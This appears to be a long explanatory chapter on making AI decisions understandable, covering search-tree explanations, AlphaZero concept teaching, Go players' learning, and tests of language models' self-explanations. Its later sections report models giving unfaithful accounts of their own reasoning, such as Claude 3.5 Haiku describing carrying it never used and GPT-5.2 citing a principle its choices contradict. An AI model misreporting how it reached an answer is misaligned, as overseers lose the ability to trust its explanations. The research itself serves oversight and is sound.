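Even a complete log may lack what the user wants to know. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the program recommends such a timid move when the student could capture the queen. The capture leads to an obviously bad exchange, so a well-guided search might never have examined it. The best explanation is then in a part of the tree that doesn't exist yet. The program must search again to find it, and the new search might show that the student was right.

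Baier and Kaisers built tools for such conversations in two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. The "why not" command compares the expected continuations of the program's move and the user's alternative. "Explore" lets the user step through the finished tree and ask the same questions further down. "Think about" makes the program search a neglected move further and report whether its choice has changed. "Expect response" lets the user fix the opponent's reply to a move and repeat the search under that assumption.

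Baier and Kaisers's program uses confidence intervals to decide whether to call an alternative "definitely worse" or possibly equal. The intervals matter because averages from few visits are unreliable. If each visit were an independent win or loss with even chances, the typical error of the average would be $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. That is 2.5 percentage points after 400 visits, but 16 after ten. An alternative that has won six of ten simulated games may therefore be much worse than a move that has won 55% of 400. They didn't test the tools on users.

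Other researchers translate questions into formal logic, so that a program can check the answer against every recorded state. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, did this for a service that assigns passengers to vehicles. If a dispatcher asks whether a passenger will arrive on time, the program can check

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

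Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated drop-off time, $t_d$ is the requested time and $t_a$ is the allowed delay. $A$ means on every branch and $G$ means at every step, so a single late arrival on any branch makes the formula false. The program therefore adds figures, for example that the passenger is late in about 10% of cases, by 19 to 27 minutes. When a question is about an alternative that the search neglected, the program extends the search before answering.

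The result is exact for the recorded tree, but "every branch" covers only the futures that the search generated. Translating a question into a formula also needs care. An and colleagues give two different formulas for whether the passenger will be late: the one above, and another that requires lateness on every branch. If 10% of arrivals are late, both formulas are false, but the dispatcher would read the first result as a warning of possible delays and the second as a sign that there is no problem. In their study, 82 people rated these explanations as more understandable, satisfying and complete than a map or a drawing of the search tree, and more helpful for judging reliability. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a bad assignment.

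Lu and colleagues left out the formulas and had a language model answer questions directly from the logged tree. In a test of 21 questions about crossing slippery ice, 15 answers mentioned all the evidence that the researchers checked for. An answer can still get that evidence wrong. Their sample answer explains a move to the left partly by the high risk of the alternatives, but gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so if the first figure is right, moving down was safer. A simple program could catch this contradiction by comparing every number in the answer with the log.

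### Using other records that the search keeps

Many search programs record more than visit counts and average values. Some enhancements to the search store how well a move has done in all simulated games, whatever the position, or how well it has done as a reply to a particular move. Others record which positions the search has proved to be won or lost. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, turn these extra records into explanations that need no game-specific knowledge. Their examples cover several games in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games.

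In one Breakthrough position, the chosen move had an estimated 87% chance of winning. Across all the points where it was played in simulated games, the same move had won only about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for an alternative. But it had won about 86% of the time when played in reply to the opponent's last move. This gives a short explanation, which is that the move is usually nothing special but is a strong answer to what the opponent just did. The explanation comes from win rates that the search used to guide its simulated games.

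Proofs are even better for explaining a move. In another Breakthrough position, the search had proved that a move won within two turns. The move's average result corresponded to only a 73% chance of winning, because the average included simulated games in which the players missed the best moves. An explanation that quoted only the average would have left out the proven win, which settled the choice and which a user could confirm by playing out the moves.

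The same system also shows how true statistics can make a poor explanation. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, it rated the position as balanced but classed 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. It reported that the estimated chance of winning with one of these, M14, was 45 percentage points higher than with the chosen move, and that the program did not choose M14 partly because it scored slightly lower on another measure. The search ran only 4,671 rounds and used 1,111 of them on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. M14's perfect record probably came from a handful of simulated games, or even one, so "The program barely tried M14" would be a more useful explanation. Kowalski and colleagues offer the system as a proof of concept and haven't tested it on users.

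### Which explanations help people

Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, asked 22 people to rate explanations of moves in SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of blocks of the same colour. Most were experts in AI but new to the game. Removing a group of $n$ blocks earns $(n-2)^2$ points, so players score more by building large groups before removing them. One explanation for a recommended move was that two moves later the player could remove 40 blocks at once, which a player can check by making the three moves. Removing those blocks earns $38^2 = 1{,}444$ of the 1,481 points the program predicted for the rest of the game.

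The researchers compared nine types of explanation. Each used search statistics, features of the board or both, and took this information from the move alone, the move and its alternatives, or the expected sequence of moves. The table gives the average usefulness ratings, out of 5.

| Part of the tree | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
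| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The expected sequence | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Respondents clearly preferred reasons they could see on the board over visit counts and scores. The finer differences between types of explanation are less certain, because the survey was small and each type used a different board position.

The researchers also wrote a deliberately misleading explanation, which gave bad features as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against the alternative. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, higher than any of the honest explanations that used only statistics, and 3.55 for understandability. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it seem thorough and distracted people from checking the reasons. High ratings therefore can't show that an explanation is correct, or even that readers noticed whether its reasons supported the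 recommended move.

In *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*, Silva, Bowling and Lelis (2021) used a curling experiment to measure what people learned. In curling, players slide rocks across ice towards a target, and the rocks nearest the centre score. The study's search program recommended placing a rock near the centre, behind another of the player's own rocks, where the opponent would find it hard to knock out.

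To justify the shot, their system sampled 10,000 slightly different shots that a player might make by mistake. It then found which features of the result, such as whether the rock touched a certain line, best separated good outcomes from bad ones. For each feature, it showed a shot whose result differed in that feature but was otherwise as close as possible to the intended one, along with the change in the chance of winning. A picture might show that missing the line lowered the chance by 12 percentage points.

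The study randomly divided 122 people, mostly new to curling, into three groups. One saw only the recommended shot and its 63.56% chance of winning. Another also saw these comparisons, and a third saw the same number of comparisons for features that the system had chosen to separate the outcomes as badly as possible. Everyone then chose between two shots in each of four new positions. The group with the well-chosen comparisons averaged 2.83 correct answers out of 4, compared with 1.68 for the group that saw only the shot. The group with the badly chosen comparisons averaged 1.61, so extra information alone didn't help. Participants could also give written reasons for their answers. Protecting rocks came up in 73% of the reasons from the group with the well-chosen comparisons, compared with 38% and 25% in the other two groups.

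This is much better evidence than ratings, since people had to apply the idea to new positions. Still, the researchers picked the training position because it illustrated the idea, tested people on similar positions, and didn't retest anyone later. The comparisons also came from separate simulations rather than from the program's search tree, so people learned why the shot was good but not how the program had found it.

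### When true lines mislead

A selection of genuine lines can still mislead. In the small search tree described earlier, move A leads to 3 or 5, and move B leads to 2 or 9, depending on the opponent's reply. Showing A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 9 would make B look far better. Both lines are in the tree and both values are correct, but the second line relies on a bad reply from the opponent. Kulveit's objection to lines picked to agree with a verdict applies fully here.

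Lines chosen at random can easily miss the reply that refutes a move. If the opponent has 20 replies and only one refutes the move, three picked at random will miss it 85% of the time. The user should ask for the opponent's best reply to each move, found by a new search that starts from the position after the move. It also helps to agree on a rule for choosing lines before seeing any, such as showing the two most-visited replies to each candidate move, so that nobody can pick lines to suit the conclusion.

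The user can also check the visit counts. If the recommended move has 5,000 visits and the alternative has 12, the user can ask the program to search the alternative further before comparing their values. The user can also ask for the best case for the move that the program rejected. If that case is just as convincing and neither case includes a reply that refutes the other move, the user has learned little about which move is better. When the program is much stronger than the user, these checks can expose a selective explanation, but they can't catch a refutation that the program missed.

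### Scoring the pieces instead of the lines

Lines of play can be long, so some researchers explain an engine's evaluation by giving each piece a score. Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* uses a method from game theory. A position can be built up from just the two kings by adding the other pieces one at a time, in many possible orders. A piece's score is the change in White's chance of winning when that piece is added, averaged over all those orders.

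In Spinnato's first example, White has two rooks against Black's queen, and each side's chances are 50%. The three pieces can be added in six orders. Adding the queen first, as two of the orders do, lowers White's chances by 48.3 percentage points. Adding it after one rook lowers them by 70.6 or 69.7 points, depending on the rook, and adding it last, in the other two orders, lowers them by 49.7. The queen's average is about 56 points in Black's favour. Each rook averages about 28 in White's favour, so the two rooks together cancel out the queen.

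The scores are easy to read and can direct a beginner's attention. In another example, White's active rook scores 56 points and Black's trapped rook only 32. But the queen's score of 56 points doesn't mean that removing it would change White's chance by 56 points. Removing it from this board raises the chance from 50% to 99.7%, a change of 49.7 points. The score averages over other boards, many of which could never arise from the game.

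The scores also don't explain a choice between two moves, because they describe the evaluation of one position. The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each piece, so Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which take around five minutes to score. A chess game starts with 30. The method can't score a king, because engines don't accept a board without one. In a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move, and the scores didn't indicate it. A player who tried another move on an analysis board could at least see how Black would reply.

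## Teaching experts the ideas a machine uses

Thompson's endgame table could show Berliner and Day the best moves but not the ideas behind them. A neural network is more promising because it has to fit what it learned from millions of games into a fixed number of weights, and some of that knowledge may be general concepts that a person could learn.

People already have some of these concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The probes could read many of the human concepts accurately, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Many became readable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was growing fastest.

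The overlap between human and machine concepts may be smaller near the output. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store human concepts in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't read.

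### Finding a concept that has no name

An ordinary probe learns from examples people have labelled, so it finds only concepts people can already name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search instead of human labels to look for concepts people can't yet name. The journal version (2025) adds the raw scores from their experiment with grandmasters.

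The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task. They represent it as a direction in one layer of the network. The direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the layer's activity. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find the weights, the researchers compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with one that it rated clearly worse. Let $z_t^+$ be the layer's activity at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of the worse line. They then look for the list of weights $v$ with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, that satisfies

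$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Setting every weight to zero satisfies the inequality trivially, so a useful solution must score the chosen line strictly higher. Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the direction leaves out whatever the comparison doesn't need. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

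Suppose a layer had only four numbers: 5, 2, 7 and 1 in the chosen line, and 3, 2, 7 and 4 in the worse one. A weight of 1 on the first number would separate the lines, but so would a weight of −1 on the last. Another comparison might rule out one of these. Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 numbers each, so they needed many comparisons for each concept. They took these comparisons from every step of the two lines, and from other worse lines that branched off from the chosen one a few moves later.

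Comparing whole lines lets the method find concepts that unfold over several moves. In one position, most players would continue attacking the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage. No single position in that line contains the plan. The researchers label the concept "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

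Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero had probably learned whatever separated the two versions late in training.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it reached a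 level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games. The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand.

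"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because the filter compares recorded games as AlphaZero's own network represents them. If a grandmaster knows an idea but it rarely appears in games, the filter would still count it as new.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all past or present holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts and worked through three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first looked for the best move by themselves, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including repeats, and 24 to 31 of these counted towards the scores. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's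 move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives the score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 points, which fits the preprint's figure better.

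All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes in this pattern that add up to 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies.

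One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two on a concept that the researchers describe in detail. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved there.

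That is a good contrastive explanation of the move, and it takes only a few sentences. But the grandmaster had to learn what this puzzle shares with others that illustrate the same concept. In a second puzzle for that concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later offers a pawn by advancing it in front of its own king. The researchers say the concept seems to involve using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description is broad enough to fit a lot of good chess, and they concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

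It is even harder to say why the grandmasters did not learn some of the concepts. On two of these, scores fell after teaching. Schut and colleagues say the new puzzles may have been harder, or the grandmasters may have overthought them. The grandmasters also had limited time and only four examples of each concept, and one called a puzzle "very complicated". Under these conditions, a drop of one or two puzzles doesn't show that people can't learn a concept.

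The improvements also have other possible explanations. Before the final test, the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's solutions to a dozen or more puzzles, and AlphaZero often chose a strange move over the natural one. They may simply have started to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level are less easily primed because they search for unobvious ideas all the time. A control group of other grandmasters could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts and then taking the same final test. The study included a comparison of this kind for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

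Splitting the puzzles randomly between the first and last sets guards against a deliberately easier final test, but with only four puzzles per concept, the final test could still have been easier by chance. The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who found an equally good move got no credit, and one who copied a mistake by AlphaZero would have got full credit. Strong Go programs, at least, have had errors that people could exploit.

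Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for a larger one, which seems right. At most, this one shows that a few examples can pass on a skill that nobody has put into words. That would be valuable to a chess player but less so to an overseer, because someone who has learned to pick AlphaZero's move in such positions still can't state the reason for it or say when the reason would fail. Roycroft had a similar problem after partly mastering the ending of two bishops against a knight.

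### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers many more people over several years. Its scores measure how good each move is, so players aren't penalized for choosing an equally good alternative. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, other players could study only its moves. DeepMind later published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, also without its calculations. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, a free Go program. Tools built on it soon displayed the moves it was considering, its estimated chance of winning with each, and its reply to any move a player wanted to try.

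Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the interval between these dates to test whether players learned more once they could see more than the moves. They collected 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and used Leela Zero to evaluate each one. They measured how much higher the player's chance of winning would have been after the program's preferred move than after the player's own. If the program's move gives 55% and the player's gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap averaged 3.49 points across all moves.

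The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. After Leela Zero's release, it narrowed markedly in the first 50 moves of a game but showed no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140.

South Korean players doing compulsory military service provided a comparison group. They could play in at most one tournament a month and had little time or computing power to study with AI. After the tools appeared, the gap in the first 50 moves fell by 0.278 points more for players with access than for conscripts. In the earlier period, when there were only AlphaGo's games to study, the difference was 0.076 points and could easily have been due to chance. Military service itself didn't seem to affect move quality, since the researchers found no significant effect among players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match.

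Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning, not just its moves. The comparison with conscripts supports this only weakly. The two estimates, 0.278 and 0.076, have standard errors of 0.094 and 0.133, so the difference could be due to chance. The timing across all players is better evidence, though it is less clear-cut than it appears. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises another study, by Choi and colleagues, which dates the turning point to the release of a free program in early 2017. In that study, move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

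Some of the improvement may also have come from more practice, since Leela Zero would respond to any position as often as a player liked, whereas AlphaGo had left only a limited collection of games. The "reasoning" consisted of candidate moves, estimated chances of winning and lines of play, and it didn't explain how the network judged a position. But it did let players ask contrastive questions by trying their own move and seeing how the program countered it. If this is what helped, people can learn a good deal from a system without an explanation of its heuristic.

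### Memorised moves or better judgement

A player can narrow the gap with a program without understanding more, by copying or memorising its moves. Shin, Kim and Kim also applied their measure to a professional who had admitted using an AI program during an online match. The player's average gap was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in 51 others.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues tried to separate memory from judgement. They used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose substantially.

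Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their records. After AlphaGo, these novel moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before AlphaGo, a novel move reduced the player's chance of winning by 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.09 points. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Players therefore seem to have become better at departing from known sequences, although the researchers leave open whether the novelty caused the better play.

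Players seem to have done more than memorise the program's choices. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the records by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would have run out. To test whether the rise in novel moves came from players repeating games between AI programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from such games to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. Copied moves would then no longer have counted as new, but the rise hardly changed.

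These tests make it unlikely that players recited whole openings, but they are less able to rule out memorized moves in one part of the board. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, and a player can use one correctly in a game whose overall position nobody has seen. A player might also remember a program's second choice, or its reply that exploits a common mistake, and playing either move from memory would pass some of the tests. Shin and colleagues claim only that memory can't be the whole explanation, and their evidence supports that.

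Copying probably explains part of the change. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a self-taught program, and suggest that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them. Go players took judgments on trust long before AI. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) describes a popular eighth move with a respectable record that disappeared from professional play soon after the famous player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996. A program's low estimate for a move could also lead players to abandon it without learning what is wrong with it.

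Beheim's study also follows the changes for longer, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change has since returned to its level before AlphaGo, and the third to fifth moves followed the same pattern. No new family of openings appeared, and the disruption was small compared with the burst of experiments in the early 1930s. Beheim concludes that people and self-taught programs had largely converged on the same openings. In chess, AlphaZero likewise arrived at many of the first moves that human players prefer.

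Chess may also show how much the gains in Go depended on players getting a superhuman program for the first time. According to Beheim, young chess players improved noticeably in the years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, but did not clearly improve after AlphaZero. Any new concepts in AlphaZero's network haven't visibly changed how well people play. Go players may have learned something even where their openings stayed the same, because Beheim's records wouldn't reveal whether a player who kept choosing an old opening now understood better why it worked.

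## Testing a language model's account of its own method

A Go player has to infer from numbers and lines of play why KataGo prefers a move, whereas a language model's user can ask the model how it reached an answer and get a reply in clear sentences. But the model produces that reply the same way it produces any other text, so the reply may describe a method the model never used. Addition is a good test case because most people know the method taught in school and researchers have traced what some models do instead.

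### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the calculation through the model's features, as they had done with rhymes. They found two calculations running in parallel, neither of which involved carrying.

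One path makes a rough estimate. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path uses only the last digits. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, so a 6 and a 9 activate a feature for sums that end in 5. The model then combines the two results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next nearest, 85, is 7 away. The estimate can therefore be off by several units and the answer will still be right.

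The reply about carrying is a good answer explanation, since anyone who follows the steps can confirm that 95 is right. But the researchers had asked for a process explanation, and the reply misdescribes how the model reached 95. Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training, where the model learned to calculate and to explain in separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, in which people carry the 1 when they add. It learned to calculate as training repeatedly adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, which never required it to describe the resulting circuits. A model can therefore get better at both skills without describing its calculations any more accurately.

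The researchers also checked that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature was active when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model again had to add 36 and 59 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

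A similar swap could show which of the two methods the model used for the original sum. If researchers replaced "6 and 9" with "6 and 0", a model that worked as the reply described would have nothing to carry and would answer 86, while a model that combined a final 6 with an estimate near 92 would answer 96.

### Addition by rotation

Other models appear to add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent a number partly as a set of positions on circles, like the hands of clocks that take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. On a circle with $T$ steps, the number $a$ sits at

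$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

The representation also includes a quantity that grows steadily with the number, which turns the circles into a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, this works as follows.

| Steps in the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
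| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two numbers' helices together at the end of the prompt. Later layers build the helix for the sum, and the layers after those turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the model uses the helix. They replaced the model's activity for one of the numbers with a version rebuilt from nine quantities, two for each circle and one for the steady growth. At the most effective layer, this version had 86% of the original activity's effect in restoring the right answer, compared with 37% for a polynomial formula with nine terms. The helix did less well on multiplication and whole-number division, so the account covers addition better than arithmetic in general.

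Researchers don't agree on how these models add. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied the same three models and concluded that the models use a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a definite algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) finds an orderly layer-by-layer process in a version of Llama 3. Some of these accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels, since a ten-step circle is one way to work out a last digit. An overseer should still be careful about applying the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku to another model. In a model that handles each digit separately, "I added the ones and then the tens" might be closer to the truth.

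People could understand a true account of either method. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would be something like "I estimated about 92, remembered that 6 and 9 give a final 5, and took the nearest number that fits." A child could follow that and even use it. The rotation method takes longer to explain, but people do the same thing when they work out that nine hours after six o'clock is three o'clock. So the difficulty of the true account does not explain why the model gave a false one. However, carrying, the method taught in school, is more useful for checking the answer. It proves that the sum is 95, whereas someone who hears "about 92" has to trust that the estimate was close enough.

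### Comparing the account with the mechanism

The most direct test is to trace what the model did and compare the result with its account. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas. As the model worked out the answer, Austin, features for Texas became active. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would therefore be a faithful account of the method, but an incomplete one, because the trace also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

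This test addresses the method itself, but each trace takes a great deal of human effort, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Since the trace comes from an approximate copy, researchers must then confirm it on the original model, as they did with the swap from Texas to California.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking self-explanations with such interventions and by rephrasing the question to see whether the account stays the same. Rephrasing takes little effort and can expose an account that the model made up on the spot. It wouldn't expose the story about carrying, because the model could repeat that story under any wording.

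Anthropic has developed a way to read a model's internal activity that uses fewer resources, called the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns the activity at a single layer into a short English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activity accurately. Šekrst and Geld argue that this rewards the wrong thing, because a description can identify a state without being true of it. Similarly, a reader can use a library's shelf mark to find a book without learning what is in it.

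The descriptions can still help an overseer decide what to trace, but the overseer shouldn't accept them as a substitute for tracing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model ignored a rigged tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. According to the descriptions, it was reusing a stored answer, and a trace confirmed this.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Overseers often can't see inside a model at all. They can still test whether its explanation helps them predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its judgement. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, such as age, both with and without the explanation. The researchers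 used 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics, and measured

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more helpful than those of other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, with the highest rates in the smallest models. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures,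 but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

These results concern influences on a choice, such as a patient's age, and not how the model combined them. The test would be nearly useless for the sum. Anyone who can add will predict that a competent model gives 96 for 37 + 59, so reading its account of carrying can't improve their predictions. The test could work with a weaker model such as GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of two-number sums wrong. A true account of its method might help people predict which ones.

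In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured more precisely how models report what influences their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 example choices per character but never the weights. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

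The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the same models' guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat can't explain the result. The models also had no record of their choices to consult. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

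Even perfect reports of this kind would leave the method open. Suppose a model chooses between flats $a$ and $b$ with weights $w_i$. It might give each flat a total score and compare the totals, or take the difference on each attribute and add up the weighted differences. The two methods always agree, because

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i) > 0$$

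The weights show what mattered and how much, which may be all a buyer needs, but an engineer can't use them to find which calculation to repair.

### Changing an internal state

A report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. For example, a model may correctly state that it is a transformer because its developers trained it to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets further conditions for introspection. The report must change if the internal state changes, and the model must not have inferred the state from its earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own, which rules out a mere tendency to say a particular word.

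Lindsey added a pattern of activity to Claude models, such as the pattern that distinguishes text in capital letters from ordinary text, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and concedes that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own states.

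Several critical studies in 2026 examined what a successful report proves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't alter its internal activity. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Lindsey's Claude models, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also detected injections with few false alarms. However, both models often reported the obsessive prompts as injected thoughts too. When the researchers had them choose between a manipulated prompt and a manipulated internal state, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

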